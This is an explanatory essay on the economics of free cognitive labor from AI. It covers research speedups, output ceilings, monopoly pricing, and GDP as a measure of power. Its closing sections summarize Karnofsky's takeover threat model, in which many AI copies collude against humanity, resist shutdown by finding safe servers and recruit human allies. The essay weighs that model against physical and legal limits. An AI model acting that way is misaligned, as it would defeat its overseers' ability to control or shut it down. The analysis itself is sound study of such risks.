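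Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that help each other. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. A richer economy can also pay for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5 percent of research in other fields makes output approach infinity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

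Software research feeds back into itself unusually directly. If AI researchers halve the computing power needed to run AI models, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each 1 percent gain in efficiency then adds 1 percent to research input. Progress accelerates if doubling research input eventually more than doubles efficiency, which requires a value above 1, compared with 0.35 for the whole economy. The 0.35 doesn't rule this out, because software may be much easier to improve. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same loop and notes that a shortage of computing power for experiments or of training data could slow it.

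*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes a different assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the paper on the first GPT model. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per chip, because running twice as many AI researchers doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

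Faster progress in software alone would mostly change when the economy reaches the limit, because the limit already assumes unlimited cognitive labor. To raise the limit, research has to improve the things that are still scarce, for example by developing better building materials or cheaper robots. AI that can think in ways people can't might make such advances sooner. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating R&D would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. They expect much faster growth if machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines.

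### Which steps of research are thinking

How much free cognitive labor would speed up research depends on what else research needs. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University and one of the three economists behind *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, models research as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between the two as prices change. If some tasks become free, the laboratory can spend the money on the others. The formula is then the same as for an economy in which all freed inputs move to other work:

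speed of research = (share of costs that is still not free)^(−1/(1−σ))

Pay for people is about two thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries. The rest goes to equipment, buildings and materials. Benjamin Jones first supposes that AI becomes infinitely good at half of what these inputs now do, while people keep all their own tasks. At σ = 0.5, research becomes 1.44 times as fast. If AI becomes infinitely good at all of that work and also takes over a quarter of the researchers' tasks, research becomes 4 times as fast, or 225 times as fast if it takes over nine tenths of their tasks.

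The last two results assume that microscopes and particle accelerators become infinitely productive along with the AI, but free cognitive labor would not make them so. The next table applies the formula to free cognitive labor alone. Only the 33 percent share comes from R&D statistics, and the other shares are illustrative.

| Kind of research | Costs that are still not free | Speed at σ = 0.5 | Speed at σ = 0.2 |
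|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure thinking | 5% | 400 times | 42 times |
| Average R&D, if researchers only think | 33% | 9 times | 3.9 times |
| Average R&D, if a quarter of researchers' work is physical | 50% | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| Mostly experiments and trials | 80% | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Benjamin Jones gives pure mathematics and software design as examples of research that is nearly all thinking. By contrast, experiments make up a large share of the work in drug development and particle physics.

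There is some direct evidence for the value of σ here. A 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, produced an estimate for the median field that corresponds to σ = 0.5. But the study compared teams of different people, so the value may not hold for people and machines. Jones also argues that σ must be low because scientists already have tools that are vastly better than people at some tasks. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a hard problem in biology but has not made drug design as a whole much faster.

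The difference between the rows affects the long-run gain in output. If research became 9 times as productive per dollar and its budget rose 7.1-fold, research input would rise 64-fold. The loop between ideas and GDP would then raise output to about 66 times what it would be without AI, instead of 20 times. This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that 64 times as much research produces ideas 64 times as fast, though researchers with the same AI tools may well pursue the same ideas. It also treats research as one field, but a 400-fold speedup in mathematics can't make up for slow progress in medicine.

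Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. A tenfold speedup of research in general would require machines to take over about half of what researchers do across most fields, however good AI became at the rest. A much smaller speedup that raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would still increase living standards about 50-fold in 150 years, instead of 15-fold.

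### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best test of what cheap thinking can do when research needs almost nothing else. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and checking a proof takes only more thinking or a computer. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the field's most famous open problems.

The remaining costs include computing and the time people spend choosing problems and reading proofs. If these came to, for example, an eighth of what mathematics costs now, the formula would give a speedup of 64 at σ = 0.5. The solved problems don't show the actual speedup, because AI companies may have spent far more on them than universities ever did. The pace may also drop once AI has solved the famous problems within its reach.

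Still, the solutions are evidence against the idea that research in general gains little from extra thinking. Talented people had failed for decades to solve some of these problems, and more thinking of the right kind was enough to solve them. But we can't infer from these solutions how fast research goes when the next step is an experiment.

### AI research in 2026

AI research is closer to the middle of the table. Much of the work is thinking and programming, but researchers also have to train models to test their ideas, which takes chips and electricity.

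In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), fits two straight lines to the data. The loss, measured in logs, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

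AI that speeds up its own development would produce a curve like this, but so could other things. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it could not use before. A model that OpenAI's president described as the result of two years of research appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is catching up and will not last.

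*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can speed up its own progress without more outside inputs, such as human labor and computing power. The loss curve can't show whether this test is met, because it doesn't separate the effect of better ideas from that of bigger training runs. Separating them would require data on how much computing power OpenAI used for each model.

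Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic and noted that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. That stage teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a model can become much more useful while its pretraining loss stays the same.

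### Fields that need experiments

The evidence from laboratory science is more modest. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, in which natural scientists who used AI published about 3 times as many papers as those who did not. The range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Scientists who adopt new tools early may already have been more productive, and discoveries may not have risen as much as the number of papers.

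Studies of drug research found that AI sped up discovery most for moderately novel drugs and for firms whose experts could recognize false leads. AI can also open up new areas of research. After AlphaFold 2 came out, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

Cheap research could also weaken the incentive to attempt difficult projects. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, a successful firm has a monopoly until a rival invents something better. AI makes ambitious projects easier, but it also shortens the monopoly by helping rivals invent sooner. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI takes over the first research tasks, then turn to small, safe improvements as it takes over more. Governments could pay for the ambitious projects instead, as they already do for much basic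 science.

Thinking can probably speed up experimental fields most by choosing better experiments. AI models can rank candidate molecules or materials before anyone spends money on testing them. If one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials works, an AI that picked only drugs that work would get ten times as many new drugs from the same number of trials, compared with the gain of 1.6 times in the last row of the table. The formula leaves out this gain because it holds σ fixed, while better selection makes each trial worth more.

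But this gain also has a ceiling. Once every trial succeeds, better choices can't produce any more drugs, and further progress requires more trials, each of which needs patients, nurses and time. If doctors have to follow patients for five years to learn whether a drug is safe, unlimited thinking won't give them the answer in one year unless it helps them find an earlier sign that regulators will trust.

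## How far output figures limit the power cheap thinking could buy

A company that controlled free cognitive labor could sell it and spend the proceeds on land, factories, lobbyists or security guards. How much it could buy depends on the price of cognitive labor. When σ is below one, a large enough increase in supply lowers the price faster than it raises the quantity sold, so total earnings fall. At σ = 0.5, multiplying the supply by 100 cuts cognitive labor's share of income from 37 to 0.6 percent. The whole supply then earns about 0.9 percent of today's GDP, about a fortieth of what people now earn for a hundredth of the work.

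### A sole owner

An owner without competitors could avoid this by selling less. The example below is this reference's own illustration, not a published estimate. One company owns all the AI that can do cognitive work, and running it costs almost nothing. The company sells *x* times as much cognitive labor as people do today. People stay in their jobs, so the total supply is 1 + *x* times today's. With σ at 0.5 and other inputs fixed, output as a multiple of its present level is

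*Y* = (1 + *x*) / (1 + (1 − *s*)*x*)

Buyers pay what the last unit adds to output, which is *s*/(1 + (1 − *s*)*x*)². Multiplying this price by the quantity sold gives the company's revenue as a fraction of initial GDP:

revenue = *s* × *x* / (1 + (1 − *s*)*x*)²

Revenue peaks when (1 − *s*)*x* equals 1. With *s* at 0.37, this happens at *x* ≈ 1.6, where revenue is *s*/(4(1 − *s*)), or about 15 percent of initial GDP.

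| AI labor sold (*x*) | Price, compared with today's pay | Revenue, percent of initial GDP | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 3.3 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 38% | 13.9 | 1.23 |
| 1.6 | 25% | 14.7 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 6.9 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.9 | 1.58 |

Fifteen percent of US GDP is roughly $4.5 trillion a year, about five times what the country spends on its armed forces, so the owner would still be extremely rich. But the company earns this money by limiting how much AI labor it sells. The United States has about 100 million cognitive workers. A company that could run a billion AI workers would earn the most by selling Americans the work of only 160 million of them and keeping the rest idle or using them for its own purposes.

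Most of the gain also goes to other people. At the peak, human cognitive workers have lost three quarters of their pay. Owners of capital and people who do other work have gained 42 percent of initial GDP, nearly three times the company's revenue, because what they supply is now scarcer and its price has risen by two thirds. If the company spent all its revenue, it could hire about 14 percent of the country's other labor, machines and land.

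A single competitor would eliminate nearly all the profit. If two companies each decide how much labor to sell, each earns the most by selling more than the other, by the equivalent of 1.6 human workforces. They can't both do that, so they keep adding labor until the price is close to the cost of running the AI. The 15 percent therefore requires a monopoly or a cartel.

It also requires σ to be 0.5. The next table gives the peak for other values.

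| σ | Most profitable quantity (*x*) | Peak revenue, percent of initial GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 million | 248 |
| 1 or more | as much as possible | no ceiling |

If σ is between 0.2 and 0.5, the range that fits the next few years, the ceiling on revenue is fairly low. Over decades σ may be close to one, and then the ceiling hardly matters. Even at σ = 0.9, a company that sold a hundred times as much thinking as the human workforce does would have revenue above today's GDP.

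The example also favors the buyers by assuming that the company charges a single price per unit and that people can still do their old jobs. A company that could offer the whole country unlimited thinking for one fee could ask for almost the entire gain, 59 percent of initial GDP. Its position would be stronger still if people had given up cognitive work and lost their skills. Even at a single price, it would then do best to sell only 0.6 times as much thinking as people do now. Output would be 21 percent below its present level, and the company would collect half of that output.

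The owner could also buy scarce things before flooding the market with cheap thinking. At σ = 0.5, unlimited thinking multiplies the income from all other inputs by 2.5. If someone already owned a tenth of the country's capital, their income from it would rise from 4 to 10 percent of initial GDP. But buying that much capital would cost about a third of a year's GDP, and the sellers might guess why the buyer wanted it.

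An output ceiling limits what an owner can earn by selling cognitive labor, as long as σ is well below one and buyers have alternatives.

### Relative and total gains

Power is relative, so a rise in total GDP doesn't show which countries have gained power. If two countries of equal size both get free cognitive labor, each might end up seven times richer, but neither would gain on the other. If only one gets it, that country takes a clear lead even under the smallest adjustment, in which output rises 59 percent and nothing else changes.

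The effect is stronger among firms, which can take each other's customers. Suppose an accounting firm has 1 percent of its market and the elasticity of substitution between firms is 5, a value chosen for illustration. If AI lets this firm alone charge a tenth of its rivals' price, its sales relative to theirs rise 10,000-fold, and it takes 99 percent of the market. If every firm gets the same AI, the firm's share stays at 1 percent. GDP rises by a similar amount in both cases.

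The winner gains less than it appears to, because the accounting market shrinks as accounting gets cheaper. A company that took over every cognitive industry this way would be like the sole owner in the earlier example, with the same limits on its revenue. The output ceiling therefore only partly limits relative gains, because it caps the total income at stake but not the share one company can take.

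A lead might also grow. Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, gave a speech in May 2026 warning that if each generation of AI helps design the next, the leader may pull ahead too quickly for outside checks to work, according to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research. GDP would show little of this while it was happening, since the lead would be in research and not yet in goods.

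### GDP as a measure of national power

Scholars of international relations have long used GDP as a rough measure of what a country can do to others. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that it is a poor measure because it doesn't subtract what a country must spend on feeding, policing and defending its own people. His example, quoted in *Power of Nations* (2021), is the Opium Wars of the 19th century. Britain won with 7,000 troops, although China had an army of 800,000 and more than twice Britain's GDP and defense budget.

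Beckley instead multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which puts Britain far ahead. If the population stays the same, this index rises with the square of GDP. A country whose output rose 59 percent would have about 2.5 times as much power by this measure, and one whose output rose sevenfold would have about 50 times as much. A ceiling on GDP would then still allow power to grow by a much larger percentage than GDP.

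I wouldn't take the square literally. GDP per person works as a proxy because countries that were rich per head usually also had better weapons, better organization and fewer urgent needs at home. Free cognitive labor might improve the weapons and the organization, but it could also put most cognitive workers out of a job, and millions of angry, unemployed people would create new costs for the government at home. AI workers need electricity, but the government doesn't have to provide them with pensions or police.

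An interview in Tufts Now (2026) describes China today as having a huge population, a massive military and unmatched manufacturing, but also debt of more than 300 percent of GDP and a dependence on imported oil, food and some advanced technology. A country has to turn its resources into usable power and sustain that power under stress. GDP therefore limits national power only partly, and estimates of power based on it can be too high or too low. China in 1840 had less power than its output implied, and a country with a modest gain from AI might have more power than its output implies.

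### Gains taken from others

Fraud, theft and manipulation can make someone richer without raising output. Some of them even add to GDP. In discussing harmful new tasks, such as deepfakes, misleading advertisements and attacks on computers, Acemoglu reads a study of Instagram and TikTok by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues as showing that the apps can bring in about $53 per user per month while making people worse off by the equivalent of $19. The study found that people would pay to use these apps while others use them, but would prefer that nobody did.

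If AI activities of this kind raised GDP by 2 percent, the loss in welfare would be

2 × 19/53 = 0.72

percent of consumption. GDP would go up, the owners of the AI would be richer, and people on average would be worse off. Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative and leaves it out of the forecast.

Critics think even that is too generous. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the paper doesn't show why AI's harms should resemble those of social media, or why bad new tasks should outweigh good ones. A 2024 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution doubts that people use AI image generators only because their friends do, since many simply enjoy them. These are good objections to the 0.72 percent figure, but they don't affect the more general point that private gains and national output can move in opposite directions.

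Someone could take at most what other people have, which is far more than one year's growth. One percent of the US capital stock is worth about 3.5 percent of a year's GDP, almost as much as the sole owner could earn in a year by selling at σ = 0.2. Taking therefore pays better relative to selling when σ is low.

Extra thinking may also keep its value longer in a contest than in production. When a town's bricklayers are all busy, more blueprints won't get more houses built. But in a lawsuit, a takeover battle or a financial market, the value of one more analyst depends on how many the other side has, and a large team may win everything if the other side has none.

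This argument is limited by the form most wealth takes, not by the output ceiling. Most wealth consists of claims, such as bank balances and shares, that are worth something only while banks, courts and other people honor them. If a thief took a tenth of the country's bank deposits, the banks would probably reverse the transfers. Manipulation is harder to undo because the victims hand over their money or votes willingly.

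### AI activity that GDP hardly shows

Output statistics may also be slow to show how much AI there is. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate how much US data centers produce. They use electricity consumption to infer how many hours each type of chip ran, then multiply those hours by the chip's hourly rental price. Spending on AI computing measured this way rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025.

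They then adjust for quality. The price per word of AI output at a fixed level of performance fell by about 97 percent a year. Models write longer answers than they used to, and after adjusting for this, the price fell by 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much each year as the year before. For training, they assume that better methods tripled what a given amount of computing could achieve. With both adjustments, AI production grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

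To compare this with GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island, which exports answers and imports electricity and human labor. The island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. In two years it had grown sixfold in dollars and more than 700-fold in real terms.

The two numbers differ because prices fell almost as fast as quantities rose, the same effect that limits the sole owner. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati in 1958 called immiserizing growth, in which a country exports more and more of a good but gains little because its price drops so far.

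But AI companies are still on the rising side of the curve. Korinek and McKelvey put revenue from AI services at $164 billion in 2025, or about half a percent of US GDP. In the sole-owner example, a seller would earn that much by supplying AI labor equal to 1.5 percent of today's human cognitive workforce, and revenue would keep growing until that share passed 160 percent. Revenue can therefore rise rapidly today even if it later reaches a low ceiling.

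These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their computing between training and answering questions, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split. Higher test scores may not make answers proportionally more useful. If all the improvement had passed straight into final goods, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present this as an upper bound and don't claim that today's GDP figures are badly wrong. A reader of Import AI objects that GDP is a trailing indicator, so it was never meant to be used as a warning about the future.

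Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, want statistical agencies to start separate accounts for AI now. They argue that human labor was a bottleneck for earlier technologies, which kept any measurement error small, and that AI might remove this bottleneck by replacing labor. Removing it would take robots as well as cheap thinking.

The output ceiling partly limits this argument, because true output still depends on physical workers such as bricklayers, however poorly statistics measure it. But an owner's capacity for cognitive work can grow several hundredfold while its income grows sixfold, and the owner doesn't have to sell that capacity. The owner can use it for research, lawsuits or attacks, none of which would show up in revenue beforehand.

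### Breaking one link

The weak links that limit output also make an economy fragile, so Jones thinks they may speed up AI's risks. Someone who misused a powerful AI against the financial system or a laboratory would need to succeed in only one place.

A low σ makes this worse, because losses are larger than an activity's share of GDP implies. At σ = 0.5, making an activity that earns 2 percent of income infinitely productive adds 2 percent to output, while shrinking it to a hundredth of its size cuts output by two thirds. If weak links are a reason to expect little from AI, they are also a reason to expect more damage from sabotage.

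Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarizes a talk on Jones and Tonetti's model, in which weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years. The summary adds that humanity may therefore have time to deal with inequality, politics and the risks of AI. This reasoning applies to dangers that come from a vastly larger economy, such as armies of robots, but not to damage to a single link, which could happen while GDP is still growing at 2 percent.

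In slides on the same subject, Jones separates people who misuse AI from AI systems that act as a more powerful species would. On misuse, Jones says that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them. By that reasoning, the risk of sabotage is greatest when everyone has cheap thinking, even though a monopoly on it would create the greatest risk of domination, as the earlier argument about exclusive access suggests.

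Jones also puts a price on such risks, using numbers that don't depend on how much AI adds to output. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when judging safety measures, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. That would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades. Jones notes that the calculation ignores how well the spending would work, and suggests that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to defend.

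The output ceiling doesn't weaken this argument either, but the power to break things is limited. A saboteur can demand a ransom or deter an attack, as small countries with dangerous weapons do, yet cannot run a country by threatening damage. Carrying out the threat would also destroy much of what the saboteur wanted.

### Hundreds of millions of AI workers

Some people expect AI to prevail through sheer numbers. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It assumes AI systems about as capable as people working remotely, rather than a superintelligence, and considers what would happen if they worked together against humanity for whatever reason. It leaves the question of whether they would do so for later.

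Karnofsky estimates the number of AIs by comparing the cost of training one with the cost of running it. Training is so much more expensive that the computers used for it could afterward run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer, until there were billions. Karnofsky thinks they could end up with an economy at least as big as the human one.

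The falling price of thinking is a serious problem for that last step, because it means that a population of AI workers as large as humanity would not automatically have an economy as large as humanity's. At today's pay, 300 million AI workers, three times the number of American cognitive workers, would earn 111 percent of US GDP. But if they all sold their work in the United States, then under the sole-owner formula at σ = 0.5, pay would fall by 88 percent and they would earn 13 percent of GDP. Three billion of them would earn less than 3 percent. A world market could absorb more workers before the price collapsed, and at a higher σ the collapse would come later or not at all.

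Karnofsky has other arguments that don't depend on earnings. He suggests that readers who ask how software without a body could be dangerous imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilization and can act only through the internet. Most of us would worry about them. They could win human allies, operate machines from a distance and invent new technology.

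Karnofsky expects that a large population of AI systems would find somewhere safe to run even if people tried to switch off their servers, though he accepts that this would make things harder for them. If AI is profitable, companies and governments will also put it in charge of more and more equipment, possibly including robots and weapons. The AI systems would then control the scarce physical inputs without having to buy them.

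Karnofsky also doubts that competition between AI owners would protect anyone. Rival companies balance each other only if their AI systems stay loyal to them. If the systems cooperate with one another, the balance of power depends on how many AI systems there are in total and what resources they have, compared with people.

A ceiling on output limits only part of Karnofsky's argument. It considerably weakens the claim that large numbers of AIs lead to large wealth. It is less relevant to inventions that make physical inputs less scarce, which depend on how much free cognitive labor speeds up research, and it is irrelevant to equipment that people have already put under AI control.

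### What force requires

The argument against all these fears is that military force depends on physical inputs such as weapons, fuel, food and soldiers, which even brilliant war plans can't replace. These inputs stay scarce when thinking becomes free, and they also get more expensive. At σ = 0.5, a would-be conqueror who started with only AI would pay about 2.5 times as much as before for soldiers and steel.

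AI itself depends on the same inputs. Jones lists the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML among the economy's weak links. Korinek and McKelvey's island imports its chips, its buildings and all its electricity, which was worth about $12 billion in 2025. A country that dependent on imports would be easy to blockade. Similarly, a government that controlled power lines, chip factories and ports could stop an AI company, or a population of AI systems, without thinking faster than they do.

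Owners and governments also have the law on their side. The 15 percent of GDP that a sole owner could earn would be highly visible, and a government could tax it, cap the price or take over the company. The owner's contracts and bank balances would be worth only what the courts allowed. This is a strong reason to doubt that a private company could turn a monopoly on thinking into lasting control of a country whose government opposed it.

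Defenders would have cheap thinking too, unless one side had a monopoly. An attacker needs to find only one weak link, while a defender has to protect all of them. This favored attackers when careful inspection was expensive, but if thinking is free, a defender can afford to inspect everything. Someone still has to replace a faulty valve or guard a laboratory door, and these jobs would be as slow as before. Free thinking on both sides would therefore probably help defense most in software, where repairs are also cognitive work, and least where people have to install repairs by hand.

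All this assumes that the people who control the physical assets oppose those who control the AI. If a government that already has an army, a police force and power stations gets exclusive use of free cognitive labor, complementarity works in its favor, because thinking is the input it was short of. Rulers have always needed large numbers of officials, analysts and officers, many of whom could refuse to cooperate, and AI could do much of their work. The output ceiling would hardly constrain such a government, because it wouldn't need to buy what it already commands. It would still need soldiers and police who obeyed, at least until robots could replace them.

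A newcomer would also need time to build factories, and a military buildup takes years and is hard to hide, which gives others a chance to respond. Better research could shorten the buildup, but the first new factories would have to be built with existing machines and workers, and the machines' owners could refuse to sell.
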